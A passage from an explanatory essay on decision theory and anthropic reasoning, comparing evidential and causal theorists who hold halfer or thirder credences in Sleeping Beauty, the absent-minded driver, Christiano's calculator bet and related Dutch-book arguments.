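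An evidential thirder can also go wrong without a bookmaker. In Conitzer's version of the two-button choice, at each awakening Left pays 5 if the coin landed heads and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. On Sunday, always pressing Left has an expected value of 2.5, and always pressing Right has an expected value of 2. An evidential halfer calculates the same values on waking and presses Left. An evidential thirder values Left at 1/3 × 5, or 5/3, and Right at 2/3 × 4, or 8/3, so she presses Right.

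### The acceptance condition

These examples all follow from one formula. Let *x*(W) be Beauty's gain in world W each time she accepts a certain bet, with losses counted as negative. As before, P(W) is the prior probability of W, and *n*(W) is the number of awakenings in W at which she has her present information. On Sunday, the expected value of a plan to always accept is the sum, over all worlds, of P(W) × *n*(W) × *x*(W). Briggs's acceptance condition is that an agent accepts a bet exactly when this sum is positive.

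An evidential halfer meets the condition because her credence in W is proportional to P(W) and she expects to gain *n*(W) × *x*(W) in W. A causal thirder also meets it, but the factor *n*(W) appears in her credence instead of her expected gain.

| Pairing | Weight in her credences | Gain she counts | Accepts when this sum is above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential halfer | P(W) | *n*(W) × *x*(W) | P(W) × *n*(W) × *x*(W) |
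| Causal thirder | P(W) × *n*(W) | *x*(W) | P(W) × *n*(W) × *x*(W) |
| Evidential thirder | P(W) × *n*(W) | *n*(W) × *x*(W) | P(W) × *n*(W)² × *x*(W) |
| Causal halfer | P(W) | *x*(W) | P(W) × *x*(W) |

The evidential thirder weights tails by the square of the number of awakenings, so her errors grow quickly with the number of copies. Suppose tails leads to 100 awakenings, and at each one Beauty can take a bet that loses 1,000 on heads and wins 1 on tails. Always accepting has an expected value of −450 on Sunday, since she would either lose 1,000 or win 100. The evidential thirder gives tails a credence of 100/101 and expects to win 100 on tails, so she values the bet at about +89 and accepts. The causal halfer omits the number of awakenings and errs in the opposite direction, as she did with Hitchcock's tickets.

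To show that the condition protects an agent from Dutch books, Briggs compares that agent with an imaginary one who bets only once in each world, at stakes increased in proportion to the expected number of awakenings. The imaginary agent accepts the enlarged version of every bet the first agent accepts. Paul Teller proved in 1973 that an agent like the imaginary one is immune to Dutch books if she updates by conditionalisation, the ordinary rule for learning from evidence. Briggs argues that a Dutch book against the first agent would yield one against the imaginary one.

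The argument needs the two assumptions behind the reply to Hitchcock, and also that a bet affects Beauty only through its stated payoff. Briggs calls odds that meet the condition "thirder odds", because they correspond to thirder credences in the ordinary way. An evidential halfer therefore bets at thirder odds despite having halfer credences.

### The driver's best plan

EDT with halfing also returns the absent-minded driver's best plan, although his policy affects how many exits he reaches.

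Every trip passes at least one exit, so reaching an exit does not rule out any kind of trip. A halfer who continues with probability *p* at each exit assigns credence 1 − *p* to leaving at the first exit, *p*(1 − *p*) to getting home and *p*² to reaching the motel. As an evidential theorist, he treats *p* as his probability of continuing at both exits. His expected payoff is then 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², or 4*p* − 3*p*², as he calculated in the bar, so he again chooses *p* = 2/3. He must divide his credence in a longer trip between its two exits, but this does not change the expected payoff, because the trip has the same payoff wherever he is along it.

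An evidential thirder's answer depends on how he handles his credences while he considers a new policy. Suppose first that he holds them fixed. If *α* is his credence that he is at the first exit, he values continuing with probability *p* from here on at

*α*(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − *α*)(4 − 3*p*).

The second bracket is his expected payoff if he is already at the second exit, where leaving gets him home and continuing takes him to the motel. When he sets out with the best plan, *p* = 2/3, *α* is 3/5. At the exit he then values keeping *p* at 2/3 at 1.6 and switching to 1/3 at 1.8, so he abandons the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein presented this reversal as a paradox. He has no reason to change his policy only if it is still best given the credences it produces. For a given *α*, the best *p* is (7*α* − 3)/(6*α*). Substituting *α* = 1/(1 + *p*) gives *p* = (4 − 3*p*)/6, and hence *p* = 4/9.

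Suppose instead that his credences move with the policy he considers. His credence that he is at the first exit is now 1/(1 + *p*) for each *p*, and the value of the policy becomes

(8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*).

This is twice the payoff he calculated in the bar, divided by the expected number of exits. Setting its slope to zero gives *p*² + 2*p* = 4/3, so the best *p* is √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.528. The division lowers the value of policies that take him past more exits, even though passing an exit does not itself reduce his payoff.

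| Reasoning at the exit | Probability of continuing | Expected payoff in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with halfing | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| EDT with thirding, credences fixed | 0.444 | 1.185 |
| EDT with thirding, credences moving with the choice | 0.528 | 1.275 |

Schwarz (2008) argued in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox depends on thirding and disappears for halfers. That is right only if the halfer's credences change with his choice. If an evidential halfer held them fixed, his credence that he was at the first exit would be 1 − *p*/2, and the same method would lead him to settle on *p* = 1/2, with an expected payoff of 1.25.

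Under EDT, the driver's choice is evidence about anything correlated with it, including where he is, so he has a reason to let his credences about his location change with his choice. For example, if he decides to leave at every exit, he can infer that he has not already passed one. Tewolde and colleagues build this into their definition of stability for EDT with halfing by calculating the agent's beliefs from the new policy.

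### One information set at a time

The driver has only one information set, as does Beauty if all her awakenings look alike. An agent in a larger problem may face several, such as a red room and a blue room, and plan a separate choice for each. In such problems, a policy is stable under EDT with halfing exactly when, at each information set the agent might reach, it prescribes what is best ex ante given its prescriptions everywhere else. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer presented this general result, and Tewolde and colleagues prove it again in their own setting.

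To see why, suppose the agent is in the red room and considers a new policy for red rooms. As a halfer, she rules out the courses of events that never include a red room and divides the prior probability of each remaining one by the probability of visiting a red room at least once. This divisor is the same for every policy she compares, because she acts on the policy only after reaching a red room. The courses of events she ruled out contribute a fixed amount to the ex ante payoff, because they contain no red room where the policy could apply. So the policy that looks best to her in the red room is also best from the start, provided the rest of her policy stays the same.

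This argument fails under thirding because the divisor is then the expected number of visits. For the driver, that number is 1 + *p*, which depends on the policy he is choosing.

The evidential halfer's decision problem is equivalent to a game in which a separate player controls each information set and all the players receive the same payoff. A policy is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no player could raise the common payoff by changing alone. An ex ante optimal policy is always stable, and if there is only one information set, only optimal policies are stable. If there are several, the evidential halfer may miss an improvement that requires changes at two information sets at once.

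Any policy that is stable for an evidential halfer is also stable for a causal thirder, but some policies that are stable for a causal thirder are not stable for an evidential halfer. Suppose Beauty is sure to wake twice in identical rooms, each with a green button and a red one. She wins 10 if she presses green both times, 1 if she presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that she expects to press red. If she is a causal theorist, she stays with red, because pressing green just once would win her nothing. If she is an evidential theorist, she compares pressing red twice with pressing green twice and switches to green.

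The evidential halfer, however, has to compare mixtures as well as single acts. For the driver, always continuing is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0, so always continuing would look stable if he compared only those two policies. He can improve on it only by randomising. A causal theorist does not need to consider mixtures, because for her the value of a mixture is the average of the values of the acts in it. For an evidential theorist, a mixture affects every copy and can be worth more than any act in it, which makes her stable policies harder to find. With one information set, finding a stable policy is the same NP-hard task as finding the best plan.

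### Why the reference class must be minimal

David Lewis held that credence in heads should be 1/2 on waking and rise to 2/3 on learning that it is Monday, so he was not a halfer in the sense used here. Draper and Pust found a Dutch book against anyone who follows him, and it works even if the agent uses EDT.

The book can be constructed with Hitchcock's totals. On Sunday, the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that loses 15 on heads and wins 15 on tails. On Monday, he tells her what day it is and offers a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. With a credence of 2/3 in heads, she values the Monday bet at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0, so adding a penny is enough to make her accept it. Together, the two bets lose her 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The bookmaker again has no informational advantage, because both of them know that it is Monday.

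Changing her decision theory cannot help. She learns that it is Monday in only one awakening in each world, so an evidential theorist and a causal theorist calculate the same stakes. A double halfer avoids the problem because her credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. She values the Monday bet at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 and refuses it. A thirder also refuses it, because her credence in heads is 1/2 by then.

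Lewis's credences are those of SSA with all of Beauty's awakenings in the reference class. SSA multiplies the prior probability of each world W by *n*(W)/N(W), where N(W) is the number of members of the class in W and *n*(W) is the number of those that have her present information. An evidential theorist then multiplies the gain in W by *n*(W). Her bets agree with her Sunday plan for every possible set of payoffs only if this ratio is the same in all the worlds her evidence leaves open. The minimal class meets this condition because the ratio is always 1.

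With a wider class, the agreement can fail even before Beauty learns the day. Suppose the class contains her Sunday self as well as her later awakenings, so that it has two members under heads and three under tails. When she wakes, heads has a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 and tails a weight of 1/2 × 2/3, so her credence in heads is 3/7. At each awakening, a bookmaker offers her a bet that loses 12 on heads and wins 5 on tails. As an evidential theorist, she values it at

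3/7 × (−12) + 4/7 × 10 = 4/7,

and accepts. On Sunday he has already sold her a bet that wins 11 on heads and loses 11 on tails. By her own rule, her credence in heads on Sunday is 3/5, so that bet looks good to her, and even at 1/2 it would be fair. She ends up 1 poorer either way. As *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* notes, Oesterheld and Conitzer also have a Dutch book against EDT with a wide reference class.

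Using all awakenings in the experiment as the reference class is safe only if they all look alike. Suppose Beauty sees red paper on one day and blue on the other, as in Technicolor Beauty, and treats her choice on seeing red as evidence only about what she chooses at awakenings with red paper. If the class includes all awakenings, her credence in heads is still 1/2, but she now counts only one loss under tails. She will therefore buy Hitchcock's waking ticket whichever colour she sees, and lose 5 overall. With the minimal class, her credence in heads falls to 1/3 and she refuses the ticket.

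### Trivial evidence and accuracy

The minimal class has the odd consequence, pointed out by Briggs, that Beauty can change her credence in heads without any help from the experimenters. She puts a coin in her pocket on Sunday and tosses it ten times whenever she wakes. The results have nothing to do with the experiment's coin, but they almost certainly differ between awakenings. After the tosses, a halfer's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to very close to 1/3, while a thirder's stays at 1/3. Briggs counts this stability in favour of thirding, apart from any bets.

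The evidential halfer's bets are more stable than her credences. Let *r* be the probability that two strings of tosses match, which is 1/1,024 for ten tosses. Her own string occurs at some awakening with probability *r* under heads and 2*r* − *r*² under tails, so her credence in heads is 1/(3 − *r*). The expected number of awakenings with her string is *r* under heads and 2*r* under tails, so she accepts a bet that wins *a* on heads and loses *b* on tails when *ra* is more than 2*rb*, or when *a* is more than 2*b*. The condition was the same before she tossed the coin, provided that she treats her choice as evidence only about awakenings with the same string. As the tosses make it less likely that she has an exact copy, she expects to make fewer bets under tails, but her credence in tails rises by enough to compensate.

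Briggs also looks for support for the pairings in the accuracy of Beauty's beliefs. The Brier score penalises a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose Beauty will have a credence of *q* in heads whenever she wakes. If the penalties at her two tails awakenings add up, her expected penalty is

1/2 × (1 − *q*)² + 1/2 × 2*q*²,

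which is lowest at *q* = 1/3. If she takes the average penalty within each world instead, the 2 disappears and the best credence is 1/2.

Briggs argues that causal theorists should add the penalties and evidential theorists should average them, which again pairs CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing. A causal theorist treats each awakening as a separate chance to be right or wrong. For an evidential theorist, the credence at one awakening settles the credence at the other, so adding the penalties would give too much weight to worlds with many awakenings.

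This argument is weaker than the one from bets. Under the terms of the problem, Beauty's winnings from Monday and Tuesday add up, whichever decision theory she accepts. Those terms don't settle whether two identical errors are worse than one, and a halfer and a thirder will probably disagree about that too.

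## Evidential decision theory without updating on observations

A halfer uses her evidence only to rule out worlds. An evidential theorist could go further and not update on her evidence at all. She would then evaluate every act using the probabilities she had before she observed anything, and an observation would matter only because it determines which copies act as she does. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* calls this view updateless EDT and argues against it.

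The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued for the view in 2021. His example involves only evidence from a slightly unreliable instrument, without sleep or amnesia.

### The calculator bet

Let X be a mathematical statement that an agent can't check in her head, such as the claim that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. She gives X a probability of 1/2. She then consults a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, and it displays "true". Someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false.

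If she thinks only of her own money, she is 99% confident in X and values the bet at 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, so she refuses it.

Suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of her, each facing this decision with her own calculator. She cares about their total winnings and expects every copy who sees "true" to choose as she does.

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
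| Copies who see "true" | 0.99N | 0.01N |
| Their total winnings if they bet | +0.99N | −10N |
| Probability after updating on the display | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If she updates before she applies EDT, she values betting at

0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N ≈ +0.88N,

and accepts. If she uses her prior, she values it at

0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N ≈ −4.5N,

and refuses. The second figure is what a policy of betting on "true" is worth before anyone has switched on a calculator.

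If the loss is L instead of $1,000, the updating agent is indifferent when 0.99² = 0.01² × L, so she will risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as if she were 99.99% sure of X. The non-updating agent is indifferent when 0.99 = 0.01 × L, so she will risk up to $99, which matches the calculator's 99% reliability.

The updating agent uses the display twice, first to raise her credence in X and then to work out how many copies are betting with her. Christiano thinks an evidential theorist who cares about all her copies can't avoid the second use and should therefore give up the first.

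In Sleeping Beauty, the double counting arises because tails produces an extra awakening. Here there are N observers whether or not X is true, and SIA and SSA (with all N copies in the reference class) both now assign X a probability of 99%. The problem therefore affects ordinary learning from evidence as well as beliefs about how many observers exist.

### What the bet assumes

The updating agent chooses wrongly only if she cares about the other copies' winnings and expects them to choose as she does. If either assumption fails, only her own $1 and $1,000 are at stake, and she would break even if the loss were $99.

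She also needs copies, but surprisingly few are enough. Once she has seen "true" herself, she expects 1 + 0.99(N − 1) people, including her, to have seen it if X is true, and 1 + 0.01(N − 1) if X is false. She will risk $900 to win $1 if there are ten copies in all, and she accepts the $1,000 bet if there are twelve.

The result also depends on which copies she thinks her choice is tied to. Suppose she thinks that if she bets on her calculator's answer, every copy will bet on the answer its own calculator displays, including those who see "false". Then 99% of the copies win and 1% lose, whether or not X is true. Updating no longer does harm, and she again risks at most $99.

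### Updating on a proof

Updating on a proof can cause an error similar to the one caused by updating on the calculator, even though a proof may seem safer than a fallible calculator. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had concluded that EDT should not be combined with any updating on empirical observations, but was unsure about updates from logic. He then constructed a case in which logical updates cause this kind of error.

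Let Y1 and Y2 be two independent mathematical statements, each with probability 1/2, and let X be the claim that both are true. The prior probability of X is 1/4. Half of the copies try to prove Y1 and the other half try to prove Y2. No copy has time to try both, and every attempt to prove a true statement succeeds.

An agent who proves Y1 and updates raises her credence in X to 1/2. Suppose she thinks those who proved Y2 are in the same position as her, and so expects them to choose as she does. If X is true, both halves have a proof and both will bet. If X is false, Y2 must be false, so only her half will bet. She therefore counts twice as much money at stake if X is true as if it is false, and will risk $2 to win $1.

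This is a bad policy. With one person assigned to each statement, there are four equally likely cases. If both statements are true, two people win $1 each. If only one is true, which happens in two of the cases, one person loses $2. If neither is true, nobody bets. The expected total is (2 − 2 − 2 + 0)/4, a loss of 50 cents. A non-updating agent would risk at most $1 to win $1, because the policy breaks even at those odds.

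Finnveden later added a Dutch book. Before the proof attempts, a bookmaker offers each person a bet that loses $1 if X is true and wins $1.10 if the person's own statement is true but X is false. This bet is worth 2.5 cents to each of them. The bookmaker then offers anyone who finds a proof a second bet, which wins $0.70 if X is true and loses $1.20 if it is false. An updating agent values the second bet at 1/2 × 2 × 0.70 − 1/2 × 1.20, or 10 cents, and accepts. Together, the two bets cost her 30 cents if X is true and 10 cents if only her own statement is. If her statement is false, she neither wins nor loses money, but the bookmaker could charge a cent for the first bet so that she loses in every case.

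Finnveden considers this argument somewhat weaker than the one against updating on observations, partly because such cases are rarer than unreliable evidence about a mathematical fact. The error also arises only if the agent sees her choice as tied to the choices of people who proved something else. If she sees it as tied only to the choices of those who proved Y1, she risks just $1, as she should. In the calculator case, the wider tie protected her. An updating agent must therefore tie her choice to a wide group in the calculator case and a narrow group in the proof case, while a non-updating agent will risk $99 on the calculator and $1 on the proof whichever group she uses.

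### How halfing differs from not updating

If N is large, some copy will see "true" whether or not X is true. A halfer who sees "true" therefore can't rule out either possibility, and her credence in X stays at 1/2. As an evidential theorist, she then does the same calculation as the non-updating agent. With fewer copies, she can rule out the cases in which every calculator displays "false", and these are more likely if X is false.

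| Copies in the universe | Halfer's credence in X after seeing "true" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 98.0% |
| 10 | 91.3% |
| 100 | 61.2% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% |

An evidential halfer will risk up to $99 in every row, because nobody bets in the cases she rules out. In a universe so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere, halfing never rules out any case, so it is the same as not updating. Not updating keeps her bets sound, but it is a strange theory of belief, since her credence doesn't change when she sees the answer of a calculator that is right 99% of the time.

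Under the definition of halfing used here, an observation matters only if it rules out a world. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defines it the same way and describes its practical implications as very similar to those of never updating. One reply to Finnveden uses a narrower definition, which forbids updating on the number of observers but allows an ordinary update on the calculator's answer.

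The two views disagree when an agent's choice affects what happens in a world that her evidence rules out. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks her for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000 if it predicted that she would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × 10,000 − 1/2 × 100 = $4,950. When the predictor asks for the money, a halfer rules out heads and refuses, but a non-updating agent still gives heads a probability of 1/2 and pays.

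If the universe is large enough for the same game to be played many times, with the coin landing heads in some places and tails in others, a halfer can't rule out either result. She then pays too, if she cares about the copies who saw heads.

A larger universe makes no such difference for the two statements, because nobody anywhere can prove a false statement. Once a halfer proves Y1, she rules out every case where Y1 is false, including the case where the people who proved Y2 bet on X and lose. If she thinks their choices are correlated with hers, she makes the same mistake as an agent who updates.

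Christiano suggests that the disagreement over cases like counterfactual mugging is partly about values. He imagines two copies, A and B, in separate but otherwise identical worlds, each with a button. Pressing A's button costs A $1 and gives B $2, while pressing B's button does nothing. While neither knows which copy she is, both have reason to press. Once A sees a letter "A" in front of her, pressing is just a gift to B, so whether she should press depends on how much she cares about B. Before the copies learn which one they are, they are in a good position to agree to value each other's welfare. A copy who has made this agreement acts as if she had not updated on the letter.

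### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Stuart Armstrong's theory, first proposed in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), also avoids updated credences and gives values an even larger role. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) uses only what halfers and thirders already agree on: the prior probabilities of the possible worlds, the agent's preferences, and the fact that identical copies act alike.

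Suppose that whenever Beauty wakes, she can pay *x* pounds for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants the largest total across her awakenings, a policy of buying is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. If she cares instead about the average welfare of her copies, two identical gains count as one. The policy is then worth 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x*, and her highest price is 1/2. Armstrong derives these answers from a principle of consistency, that Beauty can commit her later selves to a policy on Sunday if they will remember the commitment and share her preferences.

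A thirder who takes responsibility only for her own purchase will pay up to 2/3, and so will a halfer who takes responsibility for what all her copies buy. Armstrong concludes that an agent's choices don't reveal her credences or her decision theory separately. Dutch books therefore cannot be used to choose between SIA and SSA, which he considers one of the strongest reasons to think that probability is the wrong tool for these problems.

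In Armstrong's theory, the problem of whom to include in the reference class becomes the problem of whose welfare to average. Suppose Beauty cares about the average welfare of everyone alive, including M people outside the experiment. Her highest price is then (2M + 2)/(3M + 4), which rises from 1/2 towards 2/3 as M grows. This equals the credence in tails that SSA gives if the reference class includes M outside observers.

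Even a selfish agent's highest price can be either 1/2 or 2/3, depending on whom she cares about. Suppose the experimenters create either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White on heads, with equal probability, and both women on tails. If Beauty cares only about the physical person Sleeping Beauty, she ignores the heads world in which only Snow White exists. She loses *x* with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − *x* with probability 1/2, so her highest price is 2/3. If she cares about whichever psychologically identical woman exists on heads, she counts the loss in both heads worlds, and her highest price is 1/2.

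Armstrong applies the theory to Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, who uses SIA to conclude, against strong experimental evidence, that the universe is the larger of two that physics allows. Suppose the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion copies of him. If he is selfish in the psychological sense, he should bet on the larger universe only at even odds. If he wants to maximise everyone's total welfare, he should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because that many copies will win if he is right. Such odds seem less absurd when they reflect total winnings than when they express confidence in a theory of physics.

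Armstrong uses self-confirming linkings to extend the theory to agents who are not identical. A linking restricts which joint decisions two agents could make, and it is self-confirming if both agents believing it makes it true. In a prisoner's dilemma, if both players believe they will act alike, both cooperate, so the belief is true. If both believe they will act differently, each hopes to exploit the other and both defect, so the belief is false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using prior probabilities. If several linkings would work and the agents prefer different ones, they also need a way to divide the gains, which Armstrong leaves open.

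### Betting odds as an output

An agent who never updates seems to have no view about what is likely. Even after she sees a reliable calculator display "true", she still uses a probability of 1/2 for X in her decision.

Christiano replies that people often use "belief" to mean the odds at which someone would bet, and that beliefs in this sense result from the calculation, so it doesn't need them as inputs. The non-updating agent will bet on X at 99 to 1, because 0.99N copies see "true" if X is true and 0.01N see it if X is false. An ordinary update would give her the same odds. She can also predict what she will see next. If she bets that a second, independent calculator will display "true", her break-even probability is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or 98.02%, the same as for an agent who updates. On this view, EDT's calculation already performs the update, so updating beforehand would count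 the evidence twice.

However, these odds also depend on what the agent values. Suppose she cares about the average winnings of the copies who see "true", like one of Armstrong's Beauties. She then weighs a gain of $1 if X is true against a loss of L if it is false, each with probability 1/2, and will bet only at even odds. If betting odds are beliefs, two agents with the same evidence can disagree about an arithmetical claim only because one cares about total winnings and the other about the average.

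*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* also objects that Christiano uses principles such as simplicity to choose between priors, but not to choose how to update. It finds no good reason to treat the two choices differently.

Finnveden, in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, finds the case against updating persuasive but also points out a practical problem, which is that a real agent has no complete prior to go back to. The agent can give a probability when asked, but many of these answers would contradict each other. To make them coherent, the agent would have to reason and learn, and the example of the two statements suggests that an evidential theorist can't safely change her probabilities by reasoning.

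One reply to Finnveden is that some beliefs are so basic that nobody could follow EDT without them. Every copy whose choice is correlated with his must already share these beliefs, so he can rely on them without double-counting. Finnveden finds this reply plausible but not very robust. He has become less happy with EDT, in large part because he has a better sense of his current beliefs than of his prior.

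## Evidential decision theory with the self-indication assumption

An evidential theorist who can't find her prior might keep updating as thirders do and accept the consequences, such as Briggs's Dutch book, which costs her about 5 however the coin lands. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that such losses give her no good reason to change her credences or her decision theory. His defence covers both thirders and people who use SSA with a wide reference class. He has some sympathy for halfing, but thinks halfers should defend it as a theory of belief instead of pointing to the bets that thirders make.

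### Refusing the bets in advance

DiGiovanni's reply to Briggs depends on whether Beauty can commit to a plan on Sunday. If she can, she has nothing to update on yet, and her credence in heads is 1/2. She can then compare four plans for Briggs's bets, where *e* is again the small amount that makes each bet attractive.

| Plan | Total on heads | Total on tails | Expected value on Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
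| Take every bet | −5 + 3*e* | −5 + 3*e* | −5 + 3*e* |
| Take only the Sunday bet | 15 + 2*e* | −15 + *e* | 1.5*e* |
| Take only the waking bets | −20 + *e* | 10 + 2*e* | −5 + 1.5*e* |
| Take none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evidential thirder who hears about the bets beforehand and can bind herself will commit to taking only the Sunday bet. EDT recommends this because making a commitment is an act, and this one is the best available to her. A bookmaker therefore can't exploit her.

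She does need that ability, however, because foreseeing the loss is not enough to avoid it. If she can't bind herself, she knows she will accept the waking bet, and refusing the Sunday bet would only leave her 1.5*e* worse off on average. She would pay up to 5 − 1.5*e* for a way to bind herself. A causal thirder or an evidential halfer would pay nothing, since neither would accept the waking bet anyway.

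### Choosing without a commitment

If Beauty wakes without having committed herself, DiGiovanni thinks she should accept the waking bet. This looks less foolish from her position than it does from outside. Her credence in tails is now 2/3, so she values the bet she made on Sunday at

1/3 × (15 + 2*e*) + 2/3 × (−15 + *e*) = −5 + 4*e*/3.

When she wakes, she expects to lose about 5 on Sunday's bet. Accepting the waking bet as well makes her certain to lose 5 − 3*e*, which is slightly better. But a causal thirder, who doesn't double count, expects the same loss on Sunday's bet when she wakes and still refuses the waking bet.

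DiGiovanni considers the objection that someone who commits to betting like a halfer isn't really using her thirder credences. He answers that EDT ranks only the acts still open to an agent. Beauty uses her credences whenever she has a decision to make, but after a binding commitment she has no decision left to make.

DiGiovanni doesn't claim to refute other critics, who hold as a basic principle that every decision should be the best one judged from some prior. He sees no reason for Beauty to choose as if it were still Sunday, because the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. He compares her to someone facing counterfactual mugging, who should commit to paying if they get the chance beforehand, but refuse if they first hear of the game when the predictor asks for their money.

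The comparison is weak in one respect, because the person asked for money has ruled out the only world that her payment could benefit, while Beauty has ruled out neither result when she wakes. Finnveden says that a conflict between an agent's plans and her later choices might be excusable if the example is unfair, if her values have changed, or if new information brings both benefits and harms. He thinks none of these excuses applies to evidential theorists who update. Their mistakes occur in mundane situations and look to him like "surely-avoidable accounting errors".

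DiGiovanni later cited the philosopher Brian Hedden's 2015 defence of time-slice rationality as a precedent for his view. On this view, rationality governs what a person believes and chooses at a single time, and does not require her choices at different times to be consistent with each other. Beauty on Sunday and Beauty on Monday are then like two sensible people whose separate bets happen to add up to a loss. If so, the Dutch book does not show that she is irrational. But a causal halfer can defend buying Hitchcock's tickets in the same way, so time-slice rationality does not favour EDT with thirding over any other pairing.

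### Credences that depend on values

The rest of DiGiovanni's defence concerns belief. Briggs's bets guarantee a thirder a loss only if she accepts EDT and cares about the winnings from her other awakenings. If Beauty is an evidential thirder who has a duplicate but cares only about her own money, she values the waking bet just as a causal thirder does, and refuses it. So the bets could give her a reason to give up thirding only if she cared about her duplicate.

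The dependence is even stranger if Beauty is uncertain about decision theory. Suppose she gives EDT and CDT equal weight and averages the values they assign to a bet. She then counts a loss under tails one and a half times, and she will bet as she planned on Sunday only if her credence in heads is 3/7. DiGiovanni finds it bizarre that someone's confidence in a coin toss should depend on her views about decision theory or on her generosity, and he can think of no other subject where beliefs depend on such things.

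He also offers a reason for updating that does not involve bets. If Beauty is equally likely to be any of the N(W) observers in world W, *n*(W) of whom have her evidence, her credence in W should be proportional to

P(W) × (probability that she exists in W) × *n*(W)/N(W).

If Beauty was certain to exist in every world that could have produced her, the result is SSA with all observers in the reference class. If her chance of existing was proportional to N(W), then N(W) cancels and the result is SIA. DiGiovanni leans slightly towards the SSA version. He also sees some merit in the view that Beauty could not have been anyone but the observer she is, which leads to halfing.

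One commenter on the essay compares thirding and EDT to two recipes for purple paint. One recipe adds red before blue and the other adds it after, so a painter who follows both adds red twice and spoils the colour. DiGiovanni replies that SIA is about what to believe, while EDT is about what to do. That is a fair answer if the question is which credence is correct, but it doesn't defend EDT, because someone with independent reasons for a credence of 1/3 can keep it and avoid the losses by adopting causal decision theory.

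### Binding one's successors

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, raised a different objection in the comments on DiGiovanni's essay. Suppose an agent expects her future self to learn things and act on them in ways she now opposes. She may not want to fix a detailed plan now, because her future self will be better at working out what to do. In that case, she should alter herself so that she no longer updates. If most agents who are able to do this either do so or create successors who don't update, almost no agents will update in the long run. Dai finds that strange if updating is correct.

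DiGiovanni agrees that an agent should alter herself in this way, but says she should keep using the prior she has at that moment, which already reflects everything she has learned. Future agents will refrain from updating because their predecessors bound them. He has no such predecessor, so he sees nothing odd in reasoning differently from them.

Beauty will refuse Briggs's waking bet if she binds herself on Sunday, but if her first chance to bind herself comes when she wakes, her credence in tails is already 2/3, and she will bind herself to accept the bet.

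Dai then questioned why the date of the alteration should matter so much. A person could reason that he would have bound himself at fifteen if he had known about the idea, and decide to act as if he had. DiGiovanni answered that not acting this way would be a mistake only from the standpoint of an imaginary earlier self.

This explains why most future agents might not update even if updating is correct, but it also narrows the position DiGiovanni is defending, because an evidential thirder who can commit to a betting policy has reason to do so at the first opportunity. After that, she will bet on new evidence like someone who never updates.

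### Buying a ticket and making copies

In the betting examples so far, the agent could not choose how many copies of her would exist. In a comment on *EDT with updating double counts*, Christiano's post about the calculator, Finnveden gives an example where she can.

An agent has $10 and cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. She can donate the $10 now, or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She can also cheaply make as many as 1,000 copies of herself in any state of mind she likes. The ticket is worth $1 to the charity on average, so she should donate the $10.

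Finnveden calls the alternative "buy and copy". The agent buys the ticket. If it loses, she makes no copies. If it wins, she gives the $100 to the charity and makes 1,000 copies of herself, all in the state of mind she is in now, as she considers whether to commit to this policy.

If she adopts the policy and the ticket wins, 1,001 people will at some point have been in her present state: herself before the draw and the copies after it. If the ticket loses, she is the only one. As a thirder, her credence that the ticket wins is therefore

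(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 10.01/11 = 91%.

She expects the policy to raise $91 for the charity, so she prefers it to donating $10. A halfer considers only that someone is in her present state, which is true whether the ticket wins or loses, so her credence in winning stays at 1%. She therefore values the policy at $1 and donates the $10.

With *k* copies, the thirder values the policy at $100 × (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 100).

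| Copies made after a win | Thirder's expected donation | Halfer's expected donation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 | $1 |
| 10 | $10 | $1 |
| 100 | $50.50 | $1 |
| 1,000 | $91 | $1 |

Eleven copies are enough to make the ticket look better than a donation, although the copies do nothing for the charity.

Unlike Briggs's Dutch book, this example involves no double counting, because the charity receives the $100 only once. The agent's mistake comes entirely from her credence, which she can raise by planning to make copies if the news is good. The policy costs the charity $9 on average, but it isn't a Dutch book, because the ticket wins one time in a hundred.

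The example also avoids DiGiovanni's reply about commitments. Beauty can plan safely on Sunday because she won't mistake a later awakening for Sunday. But "buy and copy" is itself a commitment, and the agent plans to copy the state of mind in which she considers it. She could have ruled out the policy earlier, but if she had thought of it then, she could have planned to copy that earlier state instead, and the policy would have looked just as good.

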